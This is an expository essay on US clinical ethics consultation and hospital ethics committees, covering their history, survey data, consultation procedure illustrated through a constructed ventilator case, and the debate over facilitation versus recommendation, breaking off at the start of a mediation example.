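# Clinical ethics consultation and hospital ethics committees as models for AI moral advice

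## What hospital ethics committees and consultants are, and how they arose

Clinical ethics consultation is a service that hospitals run for people who face a moral question about a particular patient's care. Someone might call the hospital's ethics consultant when a doctor doubts whether to keep treating a dying man whose wife insists on it, or when two sisters disagree about what their unconscious mother would want. Clinicians and members of the public now put questions like these to chatbots as well. Hospitals have had people whose job includes answering them for about fifty years, and in that time the field has settled some rules for how an adviser should behave and gathered some evidence on whether the advice helps. Most of that experience comes from the United States, where the service took shape.

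### Committees, services and consultants

A hospital ethics committee is a standing body made up mostly of staff, as Hester explains in the 2016 handbook chapter *Clinical Ethics Consultation*. The staff members include physicians, nurses and social workers, and sometimes chaplains, administrators or the hospital's lawyer, though some hospitals exclude the last three for fear of conflicts of interest. Many committees add a person from the community as a check on the hospital's own bias. Committees traditionally help with hard cases, teach staff about ethics, and write or review hospital policy, such as rules on when doctors may record that a patient should not be resuscitated.

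Ethics committees are poorly suited to cases in progress. In *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, Annas and Grodin (2016) note from their experience in a large city hospital that committees commonly meet once a month, while a decision in intensive care may not wait until the evening. Hospitals therefore set up a consultation service, usually a few committee members or a small team who respond to requests about current patients. An ethics consultant does this work, alone or with others. In a small hospital, the committee, the service and the consultants may be much the same people.

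Research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, are separate from hospital ethics committees. Congress required them in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers had followed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. A board reviews proposed experiments on human subjects under federal regulations that set its scope and criteria, and researchers need its approval. No federal law has ever required hospitals to have ethics committees, as the editorial in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* issue *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016) points out. These committees consider questions from all areas of medicine, and their members usually advise and leave the decision to others.

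### Ideas that recur in the cases

Decision-making capacity is a patient's ability to understand a treatment choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. Clinicians assess it separately for each decision, so a confused patient may be able to choose which of her children should speak for her but not to decide about surgery. A patient with capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment.

When a patient lacks the capacity to decide, a surrogate decides for her. The surrogate may be someone she named in advance, a close relative, or a court-appointed guardian. The surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen or, if nobody can tell what that would be, choose what is best for her. Hester gives an example in which both are hard. Betty has had a stroke and cannot speak for herself. One daughter calls her a fighter who would want every chance, while the other sees little hope of a meaningful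 recovery and would stop intensive treatment. Betty lies in intensive care for weeks while her daughters and the doctors are unable to reach a decision.

Ethicists usually sort the considerations in such a case under four principles from a 1979 textbook by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. These are respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide for herself), beneficence (doing her good), non-maleficence (not harming her) and justice (treating people fairly, including in who gets scarce care). The Belmont Report, a US government commission's statement on research ethics from the same year, lists only respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and the editorial in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* treats that list as the framework for hospital committees too. A consultant can use either list to identify what matters in a case, but neither ranks its items. In Betty's case,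 respecting autonomy would mean doing what she would have wanted, which is what her daughters dispute.

Potentially inappropriate treatment is treatment that a patient or family wants and clinicians think they should not give. Older texts call it "futile". The newer term describes the disagreement more accurately, since a ventilator may well keep the patient's heart beating and the dispute is over whether that is worth doing. Annas and Grodin report that such disputes have become more common in large hospitals like theirs. They regard them as mostly failures of communication, made worse by families' unrealistic hopes, but this is a judgement from practice that the families involved might not share.

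### From the dialysis committee to Karen Quinlan

Hospitals had committees for morally difficult decisions before anyone called them ethics committees. *Legal Briefing* (Pope, 2011) traces ethics committees to the 1960s, to early research boards and the panels that ruled on abortions and dialysis. An abortion committee was a group of doctors who had to agree before a colleague could operate. The US Supreme Court ended that arrangement in 1973, ruling that it interfered with the rights of the woman and her physician.

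The Seattle dialysis panel became famous. Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, describes how the physician Belding Scribner devised a permanent shunt that made repeated dialysis possible. Previously, each artery and vein could be used only once. His hospital opened 17 outpatient places, but far more patients needed one. There were a few medical grounds for exclusion, but no medical basis for choosing among the remaining patients. Scribner appointed a surgeon and a group of lay people, including a minister, a housewife, a banker and a labour leader, to choose. They considered age, sex, marital status, income and net worth, education, and "past performance and future potential". When the press reported on the panel in 1962, critics accused it of ranking people by social worth, and it became known as the "God Committee".

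Aulisio does not count the Seattle panel as the first ethics committee in the modern sense. One large difference is that its members decided who would be treated, while later committees mostly advise. But the panel did put into practice the idea that some hospital questions have no medical answer and that people outside medicine may have a say in them.

Karen Teel, a pediatrician in Austin, Texas, proposed a mainly advisory ethics committee in 1975. Her article appeared in a *Baylor Law Review* issue that grew out of a law school symposium on death. *Dying Isn't Simple Anymore* (1976), in The Baylor Line, recounts that she had in mind newborns with little hope of a meaningful life. She argued that doctors make ethical judgements partly by choice and partly by default, that they are often ill-equipped to do so and may run legal risks without noticing, and that hardly anyone discusses the decisions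 with them. She wanted a regular forum where physicians, social workers, lawyers and theologians would explore all the options for a particular patient and share responsibility for the decision. She thought the committee might one day take on a legal status.

Teel also wrote that many hospitals already had such a committee. That seems overstated, since a national survey that Aulisio cites found them in about 1 percent of US hospitals in the early 1980s.

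Her proposal became known nationally through a court case. In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, who was 21, lost consciousness after a drug overdose and was left in a vegetative state on a respirator. After some months her parents asked the doctors to remove it. The doctors and the hospital refused because they regarded removal as euthanasia, as did the American Medical Association at the time. The trial court ruled against the family that November, according to the National Catholic Reporter. In March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that the constitutional right of privacy covered refusing such treatment and made her father her guardian.

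The judges quoted Teel at length in *In re Quinlan* (1976). They most liked "the diffusion of professional responsibility for decision", which they compared to having several judges hear an appeal. They expected a committee to protect the doctor and the hospital, and to catch cases in which a relative or physician had an unworthy motive. They thought that asking a court to confirm every such decision would intrude on the medical profession and be "impossibly cumbersome".

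The procedure they then ordered was much narrower than Teel's forum:

1. The guardian and the family agree to end life support.
2. The attending doctors conclude that the patient has no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state" and that life support should stop.
3. The doctors consult the hospital's ethics committee.
4. If the committee agrees about the prognosis, the doctors may withdraw life support, and nobody who took part is liable in civil or criminal law.

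At the third and fourth steps, the committee checks a medical forecast, not whether stopping treatment would be right. New Jersey soon renamed these bodies "prognosis committees" and restricted them to neurologists and neurosurgeons, according to Annas and Grodin, and no other state gave its committees the power to confer immunity. So most ethics committees never became the kind of body described in the judgment that made them famous. Quinlan's respirator was removed in May 1976, but she kept breathing without it and lived until 1985.

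### How a suggestion became a requirement

In 1983 the President's Commission, a federal advisory body on medical ethics, endorsed ethics committees in its report on decisions to forgo life-sustaining treatment. Hester credits the Commission with defining the three jobs that committees still have. Its support mattered because it came from outside the courts and covered hospital ethics in general, whereas *Quinlan* had dealt with one kind of patient.

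The other push for committees in those years came from a dispute over treating newborns with disabilities. The Reagan administration issued the Baby Doe rules, which opened hospitals to federal investigation if they withheld treatment from infants with disabilities such as Down syndrome. The American Academy of Pediatrics responded by recommending that every hospital with a neonatal intensive care unit set up an infant bioethics committee, and the American Hospital Association also backed committees as an alternative to investigators. Courts threw out the administration's rules. A later rule, issued in 1985 under child-abuse legislation, called for aggressive care unless it would merely prolong dying, would fail to correct all of the infant's life-threatening conditions, or would otherwise be futile for survival. In a short history, Hester writes that the Baby Doe rules required ethics committees,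 which is too strong. Annas and Grodin's account, in which pediatricians offered committees as a substitute for the rules, fits the order of events better.

By the late 1980s over 60 percent of US hospitals had an ethics committee. Aulisio attributes the growth to a need common to the Seattle, *Quinlan* and later cases, in which new technology created unprecedented choices that had to be made quickly and depended on values the people involved did not share. Annas and Grodin stress the fear of legal liability, and recall that an American Hospital Association committee once recommended three lawyers for every ethics committee, one for the hospital, one for the committee and one to be neutral. The timing somewhat favours the legal explanation. The need Aulisio describes was plain by 1976, but several years after *Quinlan* hardly any hospital had a committee, and the rapid growth began when the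 government threatened to investigate.

As committees spread, more people did consultations, and in 1986 some of them founded the Society for Bioethics Consultation to study and support the work. It later merged into the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which publishes the US competence standards for consultants. Consultants did not agree on what their role was. In *What is a Clinical Ethicist?*, Moreno remembers people asking in the late 1980s and 1990s whether the ethicist was an applied philosopher, a facilitator, an educator, a moral witness or a kind of secular priest, and whether only physicians should qualify.

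Critics doubted that ethics consultants had any special expertise. The journalist Ruth Shalit argued in 1997 that a surgeon who recommends amputating a gangrenous limb relies on facts and criteria that everyone accepts, while a philosopher's criteria vary between cultures and people. Moreno thinks her example is loaded, because an ethicist in that case would be asking whether the patient understood and consented, but he concedes that the variety of moral norms "isn't easily dismissed". Hester defends the specialism by comparing it to cardiology, since every doctor learns about the heart but still calls a cardiologist for a difficult case. The comparison is a fair argument for practice and training, but a weaker answer to Shalit, because cardiologists, unlike ethicists, can usually find out whether they were right.

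In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled on Nancy Cruzan, a Missouri woman in a permanent vegetative state whose parents wanted her feeding tube removed. The state won because the Court let it demand clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, but the Court also recognised that a competent patient has a constitutional interest in refusing unwanted treatment. Congress then passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals to tell patients about their rights. The last step came in 1992, when the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, began requiring them to have a "mechanism" for dealing with ethical issues. It had previously only recommended one, and it did not specify what a mechanism was. Aulisio thinks this sequence was no coincidence. By the end of the decade, more than 90 percent of hospitals had a committee. The American Medical Association's code states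 that all hospitals should provide access to ethics consultation (Chaet 2016, *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions on Ethics Committees and Consultations*).

### How far the service has spread

Ellen Fox, a physician and ethics researcher, has led two national surveys of ethics consultation in US general hospitals. She and her colleagues carried out the first in 1999 and 2000 and published it in 2007. The second, reported in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021), used a random sample of 600 hospitals, of which 462 took part between March 2017 and September 2018. It repeated enough of the first survey's questions to allow a comparison.

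| | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
| Hospitals whose service handled a case in the past year | 63% | 74% |
| Estimated cases a year, nationally | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Estimated people doing consultations | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Median cases a year per service | 3 | 3 |
| Services that generally use a small team | 68% | 65.1% |
| Services that generally use the full committee | 23% | 16.3% |
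| Services that generally use a single consultant | 9% | 18.6% |

The number of cases nearly doubled while the median stayed at three, because almost all the growth was in hospitals with 400 beds or more. Services in hospitals with at least 500 beds handled a median of 32 cases a year, and those in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds handled one. Half of all US general hospitals are that small, and only 55 percent of them had handled any cases in the past year. Fox told the Greenwall Foundation, which paid for the second survey, that large and small hospitals are "two completely different worlds" (*After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain*, 2021).

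Few people who do ethics consultation are ethicists by profession. In the second survey, 24 percent of those who had handled cases were doctors, 23 percent were nurses, and about 11 percent were social workers, while chaplains and administrators made up 9 to 10 percent each. Only 2.8 percent were philosophers, and 2.0 percent were described as ethicists or bioethicists. Only 8 percent of all practitioners had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics.

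These figures are approximate. Fox and colleagues relied on one "best informant" in each hospital, who probably answered from memory, and extrapolated the national totals from their sample. The estimate of 68,000 covers only what informants counted as case consultations, so it may well leave out quick advice given in a corridor.

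## How a consultation runs, from request to written record

An ethics consultation differs from quick advice in a corridor mainly in its procedure, which the US competence standards set out. The third edition of those standards came out in September 2025, according to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Bioethics Bulletin* (2026). The openly available text is the 2024 review draft, ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, and the published wording may differ.

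The other detailed guide comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. *Ethics Consultation*, a 2006 primer by Ellen Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues, divides the work into five steps, called CASES: clarify the request, assemble the information, synthesize it, explain the synthesis, and support the process afterwards. Fox, who led the national surveys, was head of the VA's ethics center at the time. The ASBH draft reuses whole passages of the primer, so agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

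A constructed case helps show what each step is for. Mr Adler, 71, has spent 15 days on a ventilator with severe pneumonia. He is sedated and cannot make decisions. His son Daniel visits every day and wants the ventilator stopped, because his father always said he would never live on a machine. His daughter Ruth lives in another state and has told the ward by phone that she disagrees. The intensive care doctor, who has discussed the matter only with Daniel, calls the ethics service and asks whether she may stop treatment.

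### Who may ask

The doctor requested this consultation, but a nurse, Daniel or Ruth could have done so too. In its draft, ASBH tells hospitals to accept requests from patients, relatives, surrogates and staff, and to state in writing that nobody in authority may veto a request. That includes the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. She is often a party to the dispute, and if she could block the consultation, a nurse who doubted her treatment plan would have nowhere to raise the concern.

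The attending physician must know about the request, and she may refuse to take part. In *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a 2009 account of their own practice, Orr and Shelton decline to do a formal consultation if the caller wants to keep it secret from her. They offer instead to meet the caller and help him work out how to cope. Some hospitals at that time still let the attending physician veto a request, though Orr and Shelton had very rarely met an objection. According to a 2024 Defense Health Agency training slide, Fox's second survey found that every hospital lets anyone involved in a case request a consultation.

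Patients and relatives may have the right to request an ethics consultation without knowing it. The trade journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports that most patients and relatives at Children's Minnesota do not know what a clinical ethics service is, although the service there is open to all of them.

Callers need "standing", which Fox and colleagues define as a rightful part in the case. A journalist, or a visitor who overheard something on the ward, does not have it. Fox and colleagues also advise against anonymous requests, because the consultant cannot check the caller's standing or ask what the worry is, and most such requests amount to accusations. ASBH notes that some hospitals do accept them, and says staff should always be able to speak to a consultant in confidence. Confidentiality is limited when the consultation is about a current patient, since colleagues may guess who called.

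Chester County Hospital's *Ethics consultation* page tells patients that consultants do not investigate complaints or misconduct. If consultants investigated staff, the service would become known as the "ethics police", and staff would have good reason not to call it. Legal, medical and spiritual questions go to the people qualified to answer them.

### Clarifying the question

Orr and Shelton like to open the first conversation by asking how clinical ethics can help. A caller may answer that the team wants help deciding what to do. That is not yet an ethics question, and the underlying problem may turn out to be a breakdown in communication. The consultant also needs to know what sort of help the caller wants. The Veterans Health Administration's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008), a form for writing up cases, lists seven kinds, including a forum for discussion, an interpretation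 of policy, a recommendation about care, and moral support. At this stage the consultant explains that she will not take over the decision or simply endorse what the team already thinks.

She then writes down the ethics question. VA consultants use a set wording that begins with "Given", names the uncertainty or conflict about values, and asks either what decisions are ethically justifiable or whether one particular decision is. For Mr Adler the first version might read, "Given the son's report that his father would not want to live on a ventilator, and the doctor's duty to give him a chance of recovery, is it ethically justifiable to stop?" Fox and colleagues think framing the question can be the hardest and most important part of a consultation, because a badly framed one can misdirect all the work that follows. They treat the first version as provisional, and the consultant returns to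 it once she has the facts.

### Notice and consent

The consultant tells the patient or surrogate that a consultation has begun and why, explains the process, and invites them to take part. Otherwise, staff and an ethicist could decide a patient's treatment without the family knowing. Nobody has yet established who Mr Adler's surrogate is, so the consultant should tell both children.

ASBH allows a few exceptions to telling the patient about a consultation. For instance, doctors might ask whether they may leave one treatment option unmentioned, and telling the patient about that consultation would reveal the option. The hospital should then formally review the case to make sure leaving the patient out was appropriate.

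Consultants disagree about whether they also need the patient's consent. Some want the requester to obtain it before the consultant arrives. Orr and Shelton think this is unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, since a family who hears of an "ethics consultation" from someone else may fear a legal proceeding. They prefer to have a nurse or junior doctor introduce them, explain their role in person, and stop if the family declines. Fox and colleagues also reject a formal consent procedure, arguing that a consultation is not a treatment. But they hold that taking part is voluntary and that a consultant should think hard about whether to continue if someone objects. In its draft, ASBH calls it controversial to go ahead after a patient refuses, and does not settle the question.

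The argument that a consultation is not a treatment is weaker than it looks. Fox and colleagues also argue that consultants may read a patient's record without special permission because US privacy law counts a consultation on a current patient as part of treatment. The two arguments use the word "treatment" for different purposes, and a doctor who asks a colleague's opinion does not usually get a signed form either. But Orr and Shelton usually read the chart before they meet the family, so a patient who declines at the introduction does so after a stranger has read her file.

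However, a right to stop the consultation would sometimes protect relatives with unworthy motives. The judges in *Quinlan* hoped that committees would catch such relatives, who have good reason to refuse a consultation. Staff may also need advice about their own duties, whatever the family thinks. It seems reasonable to let relatives stay out of a consultation but not prevent it. A patient with capacity who objects has a much stronger claim, since the consultation is about her own care and she can speak for herself.

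### Reading the record and hearing each party

The consultant reads the patient's record herself because callers' summaries leave things out. She looks at nurses' intake forms, social workers' notes, earlier admissions and any advance directive, a document in which a person states his wishes about treatment or names someone to decide for him. Fox and colleagues insist that she read the directive itself, not a description of it. They add that the record can also show the staff's feelings, and that sadness about a dying patient may explain why staff are reluctant to limit treatment. Mr Adler's record names Daniel as next of kin and contains no directive.

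The consultant next talks with people who know the patient. The bedside nurse knows how he has been over the past day or two. The family doctor may know what he said about such treatment when he was well, and Orr and Shelton find that hospital doctors often forget to ask. The consultant also visits the patient, even if he cannot respond, because she may see that he enjoys the television or is in distress. A VA consultant who skips the visit has to write down why.

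The first account a consultant hears tends to influence her most, whoever gives it. Fox and colleagues advise her to deliberately consider the opposite of her first impression, check important claims with a second source, and question words that hide a judgement. A kidney specialist who calls dialysis "futile" may mean that it cannot safely work, or that it would work but she thinks the benefit to a patient with severe cognitive impairment is too small.

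The doctor had described Ruth as "not ready to let go". When the consultant phones her, Ruth explains that her father had pneumonia three years ago, spent nine days on a ventilator and came home. He told her that he would go through it again for a chance of getting home, but would not stay on a machine for good. Daniel had heard only the second part. Ruth also says that her father signed a form naming her to make his medical decisions, and the family doctor sends the original.

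The first version of the question no longer fits, because Daniel and Ruth agree about what their father would refuse but differ over whether he is in that situation. The consultant asks the doctor what she means by a "poor" outlook, and the doctor estimates that 30 in 100 patients like him would be off the ventilator within two weeks. The new question is what decisions are ethically justifiable, given that Mr Adler would accept a ventilator for a chance of going home but not permanently, and that nobody yet knows which outcome he would have. Ruth, not Daniel, has the authority to answer it.

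Some ethicists never meet the family. In a method that Orr and Shelton attribute to Rhodes and Alfandre, the ethicist discusses the case with the clinicians in a conference room and leaves the documentation to them. Orr and Shelton grant that this may make clinicians more involved in the analysis and more confident about the next case. But an ethicist using this method would have heard about Ruth only from the clinicians, as the daughter who was not ready to let go.

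### The formal meeting and the analysis

Fox and colleagues recommend that consultants gather the facts first and then hold a formal meeting if there is a reason to, such as relatives who doubt that anyone has represented their views fairly. Some consultants instead call a meeting in every case and use it to collect the facts. Fox and colleagues advise against this because meetings take time to arrange, someone may arrive without a key piece of information, and nobody can check a claim on the spot. Families may also find it intimidating to face several hospital staff at once.

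A private conversation with each person before the meeting makes it easier for the patient or surrogate to speak openly. At the meeting, the consultant sets ground rules, gives everyone a turn, and asks doctors to replace words like "rare" and "likely" with numbers, because people understand them very differently. The danger is that the people with the least power in the room, usually the family, leave without a proper say. In the Adler case, a meeting also lets Daniel hear from his sister what their father said after his first illness.

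The consultant then applies laws, policies, professional guidelines and comparable cases to the facts. The four principles give her limited guidance because they are not ranked. Reasoning from accepted similar cases, which philosophers call casuistry, is more practical, but a small difference between a familiar case and the new one can matter morally. Fox and colleagues suggest combining approaches and having other consultants criticise the result.

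In Fox and colleagues' experience, a surprising number of consultations need little analysis once the consultant has established who has the right to decide. If that person is an authorised surrogate, the consultant should not second-guess them without strong grounds. Fox and colleagues cite research that patients often want their surrogate to decide even if the surrogate would choose differently than they would.

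Stopping Mr Adler's treatment now would go against what he told Ruth and against the person he chose to decide for him, while continuing it without limit would go against what both children remember. A two-week trial with a fixed review date fits everything the consultant has learned, and she can propose it, though consultants have rules about how far to press a recommendation. In a real family, Daniel might still object.

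### The note in the chart

The consultant writes a note in the patient's medical record, where staff, the patient and the surrogate can read it. Without the note, staff who missed the meeting would hear about it second-hand, and nobody could check the reasoning later. Some hospitals worry that notes increase their legal risk, but ASBH says that a consultation that affects care and leaves no record falls below the professional standard. ASBH also asks for neutral language, which rules out calling a family "difficult". Orr and Shelton add that consultants should not write commands. They would write that it would be ethically permissible to stop the ventilator, rather than "stop the ventilator".

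Consultants use several methods, which differ in what the consultant must write down. One, the four-box method, comes from *Clinical Ethics*, a textbook by Jonsen, Siegler and Winslade.

| What the consultant records | Four-box method | VA's CASES form | Orr and Shelton's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ethics question | No box | At intake, and again after gathering the facts | At the top, as first asked |
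| The facts | Medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life, contextual features | Medical facts, patient's preferences and interests, other parties' preferences and interests, ethics knowledge | One narrative with every fact that the analysis uses |
| Sources | No box | Whether she read the record and saw the patient, with reasons if not; people interviewed | List of informants |
| Who should decide | No separate box | Name and reason | In the discussion, where it is an issue |
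| Options | No box | Each one considered, and why it was or was not justifiable | Permissible and impermissible options, as recommendations |
| Afterwards | No box | What happened, self-criticism, wider problems in the hospital | Follow-up notes in the consultants' own files |

The four boxes sort the facts of a case, and they are useful mainly because a beginner who fills them all is less likely to forget a fact. They can be part of a fuller report, but Orr and Shelton print a sample note that uses them in place of the narrative. It concerns a 68-year-old woman on dialysis who refuses most treatment when it is offered but has also refused a do-not-resuscitate order. The consultant advises respecting her refusals and tells the doctors to judge resuscitation by whether it would benefit her. The note never reconciles that advice with her refusal of the order, but readers can notice the gap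 because the consultant recorded that refusal.

Orr and Shelton's format allows no new facts after the narrative. In their other sample, doctors ask whether to seek a court order to treat a critically ill newborn whose parents, Jehovah's Witnesses, refuse blood transfusion and a heart-lung machine. The narrative includes two outside specialists' estimate of a 70 to 80 percent chance of intact survival with the machine, because the later argument depends on it. The discussion sets out what clinical ethicists generally accept about such refusals, then applies it to this child. The consultant concludes that the doctors may wait a short while out of respect for the parents, but must approach a judge before it is too late to save her.

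Of these methods, the CASES form requires the consultant to record the most, and it is the only one that has her re-examine the question in writing, which was the decisive step in the Adler case. However, VHA's software required consultants to fill in the question, the patient visit and the recommendations, but not the rejected options, the follow-up or the self-criticism. No one knows which method gives better advice. Orr and Shelton themselves wrote that the field had not adequately compared its approaches.

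### Review afterwards

After the consultation, the consultant finds out what happened to the patient, reviews her own work critically and asks whether the case points to a wider problem. In the Adler case it does, since the hospital treated a man for 15 days without learning that he had named someone to decide for him. Better questions at admission would spare other families the same problem. The VA (2023) also gives patients a voluntary feedback form and assures them that their care will not depend on whether they fill it in. Reviewers can also score the written note.

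Many services probably do less than this, and those that never follow up will not find out about their mistakes. Kusterbeck reports that some lack the resources to write a full policy or collect any feedback. An ethicist quoted in the article finds this understandable in small teams but thinks it stops the field from demonstrating its value.

### Curbside consultations

A curbside consultation is informal advice on a current case, based only on what the requester says. Suppose Mr Adler's doctor had met the consultant in a corridor and asked whether she could stop a ventilator when the patient cannot decide and his son says his father would not want it. The consultant might have answered that she could, if the son had the authority to decide and was right about his father's wishes. That answer would have been correct, but neither condition held, and the doctor had no reason to suspect this.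 More careful reasoning would not have helped the consultant, because Ruth and the family doctor had the missing facts.

In its draft, ASBH tells consultants to generally decline requests for informal advice, however simple the question seems. The requester's account may be incomplete or wrong, and may change as more information comes in. Other people may hold morally relevant views that the requester has not passed on. Informal advice also skips the notice to the family and the note in the chart, so the people who could correct it don't know the consultant gave it.

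A consultant who feels she has to respond may still speak in general terms. She should make clear that her answer depends on the information she has been given, give no recommendation for the particular patient, and encourage the caller to request a consultation. She could tell Mr Adler's doctor that stopping a ventilator is generally permissible when the rightful decision-maker concludes that the patient would not want it, but that she cannot tell whether this is such a case until she has spoken to the family. She may freely explain hospital policy, discuss an ethical topic, or analyse a hypothetical or past case, since none of these concerns a current patient.

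Practice is looser than the rule. American Medical News (2008) told doctors that a phone call may be enough for a straightforward question, such as whether stopping a pacemaker is ethical or which relative comes first as surrogate. ASBH also uses the pacemaker example, but says that a question about one patient's device, unlike a question about the practice in general, usually calls for a full consultation. A doctor who asks about pacemakers in general may well have a patient in mind, so the consultant has to check.

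Some services also settle simple matters informally with families. Kusterbeck gives the example of relatives who ask whether doctors can follow a patient's known wishes when nobody has formal authority to decide. They can if the evidence of those wishes is clear, and explaining this takes a few minutes. This reassures the family, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is clear.

Even a general answer about the order in which relatives decide for a patient can mislead, and it is safer when it tells the caller what to check. If the consultant had told Mr Adler's doctor only that a patient's adult children rank equally, the doctor would not have learned about the form that put Ruth first. If the consultant had given the whole order, beginning with anyone the patient had appointed, the doctor might have asked whether Mr Adler had appointed someone.

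The strongest objection to the rule is the time it requires. Fox and colleagues estimate that even a straightforward consultation takes several person-hours, and a complex one 20 or more over a week. A busy doctor whom the consultant turns away may simply decide without advice. Neither Fox and colleagues nor ASBH gives figures for how often corridor answers go wrong, so the case for the rule rests on reasoning and experience. One ethicist, quoted in Relias Media's *Did ethics consults occur too late?*, handles this by offering informal suggestions and, in the same conversation, a formal meeting with everyone involved. A few hours seem justified for a decision that can't be undone, such as stopping a ventilator.

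## Advising without deciding: facilitation, mediation and recommendation

Once the consultant in Mr Adler's case knows the facts, she has to decide what role to play. She could tell the doctor which course is right. She could bring Ruth, Daniel and the doctor together and accept whatever they agree on. Or she could explain which choices are defensible and help Ruth, who has the authority, to choose among them. ASBH built its competence standards around this last role, and American consultants have argued about that ever since.

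### Why ASBH chose facilitation

Early ethics consultants often gave verdicts on the ethically best course, much as a medical specialist advises on treatment, according to *Ethics experts and fetal patients*. In *Core competencies for ethics consultations* (2008), Anita Tarzian, a nurse and ethics consultant who led the first revision of ASBH's standards, describes the attitude as "We know what the right answer is". She recalls that physicians did not want anyone telling them what to do.

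ASBH's first edition, in 1998, endorsed a different role, ethics facilitation, and distinguished it from "pure" facilitation. Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, recounts that the second edition, from 2011, named two rival models. In the authoritarian model, the consultant acts as the main decision-maker and imposes her own moral view. ASBH holds that the decision belongs to the patient, the surrogate or whoever else has the right to make it. In the pure consensus model, the consultant aims only at agreement. ASBH rejected this model because people can agree on something that violates widely accepted ethical and legal norms.

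In ethics facilitation, the consultant also works towards agreement, but only within the acceptable range, meaning the options that prevailing ethical, legal and professional norms permit in the case. In Tarzian's example, a patient has written in a living will that he does not want doctors to keep him alive in certain circumstances. Those circumstances arise, but others suggest that he could stay on a ventilator. Suppose his relatives and doctors all come to accept this. A consultant who wanted only consensus could stop there, but an ethics facilitator has to tell them that their agreement is unacceptable because the patient ruled it out.

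Tarzian said in 2008 that some people had taken "facilitation" to mean complete neutrality, with a consultant who helps people talk but never rules out an option. This misreading is understandable because the word suggests neutrality.

### From the acceptable range to a decision

The consultant works out the range of ethically acceptable options from professional codes and guidelines, the bioethics literature, the law and hospital policy. In a religious hospital she also follows its doctrine. ASBH's example is the Ethical and Religious Directives, the US bishops' rules for Catholic health care. The acceptable options for the same patient may therefore differ between two hospitals in the same city.

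In Mr Adler's case, the range of justifiable options excludes stopping the ventilator now and continuing it indefinitely, but includes several versions of a trial with a review date. The consultant can say plainly that the two extremes are unjustifiable and explain why. She has no comparable reason to insist on two weeks instead of three, so she leaves the length of the trial to Ruth and the doctor.

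If the parties cannot agree, the consultant asks who the rightful decision-maker is, usually the patient or the surrogate. Under ASBH's draft third edition, neither of them may demand treatment that clinicians consider medically inappropriate. Clinicians decide which treatments to offer and how to carry them out, and an administrator may decide what the hospital provides. When nobody's authority is clear, the parties need a fair procedure, which in some hospitals includes a committee that can settle the matter, with the courts as a last resort.

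Facilitators make recommendations, mostly about process, such as contacting a patient's daughter, assessing his capacity or holding another family meeting in a week. A consultant should also recommend against an unethical plan, and when only one option is justifiable, she should say so and explain what is wrong with the others. If the parties insist on something clearly unacceptable, she warns them that she may have to report an egregious violation, such as a refusal to report a serious medical error.

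When several acceptable options remain, ASBH tells ethics consultants to be careful about recommending one of them, even if they prefer it. The best decision is the one that fits the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgement, and the consultant is not the authority on either.

ASBH illustrates the difficulty with a terminally ill patient who has capacity and clearly wants doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Her family is unwilling to "give up" and presses her to continue, and she agrees to wait for a time. Stopping now and waiting are both acceptable, and the choice is hers. The consultant may talk to the family about the importance of respecting the patient's values, and may guide the discussion in a way that strengthens her authority, but should not push her towards stopping. ASBH concedes that there is a "fine line" between educating someone and unduly influencing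 them, and suggests that summing up each party's views can help keep the discussion balanced.

The family, however, is already influencing the patient. If the consultant says nothing to her for fear of adding to the pressure, she hears only the family's arguments. Reminding her that she may stop treatment whenever she likes may tip her towards stopping. It still seems the better course, because the reminder is true, it concerns her own rights, and she can still choose to wait. She may have good reasons to wait, since giving her children time to accept her death could matter more to her than avoiding another week of treatment. The consultant can find out in a private conversation whether she wants to give them that time or is yielding to pressure.

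*Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) provides some evidence on how often people want more than facilitation. It covers all 243 consultations carried out by the ethics service at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, between September 2008 and December 2019. The service starts every case with a facilitated meeting. It then gives a recommendation if the parties ask for one or have settled on something ethically unsupportable.

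Consultations led to a recommendation in 131 of the 236 cases with a recorded outcome (about 56 percent), always at the parties' request. Recommendations were more common when a physician had requested the consultation, and less common when relatives attended or when personal conflict was part of the problem. About 57 percent of facilitated meetings with staff alone led to a recommendation, compared with 17 percent of those with relatives.

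In 11 years, these consultants never had to reject a solution that the parties had worked out. Perhaps people seldom want anything outside the acceptable range, in which case the dispute over who sets that range matters in fewer cases than the literature suggests. But a facilitator sat in those meetings and may have steered people away from unacceptable ideas before anyone settled on them. Schmitz and colleagues used the service's own records, and their institute had helped found the service, so an outsider might have classified some cases differently.

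### Mediation and the principled resolution

Mediators help the parties to a dispute reach their own agreement. Lawyers have long used mediation in civil cases. Nancy Dubler, a lawyer who directed the bioethics division at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, and Carol Liebman of Columbia Law School adapted it for hospitals in their 2004 book *Bioethics Mediation*. *Mediation offers strategy for ethical conflicts* (2004), a newsletter report on the book, includes one of their cases.

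Mr D, who is 82, has an infection and a wound from heart surgery that will not heal. He had told the intensive care staff that he did not want to be "kept alive on machines", but his wife insists on every available measure. The staff have hinted, but not said outright, that he is dying. A nursing supervisor asks for an ethics consultation, and the hospital sends a mediator.

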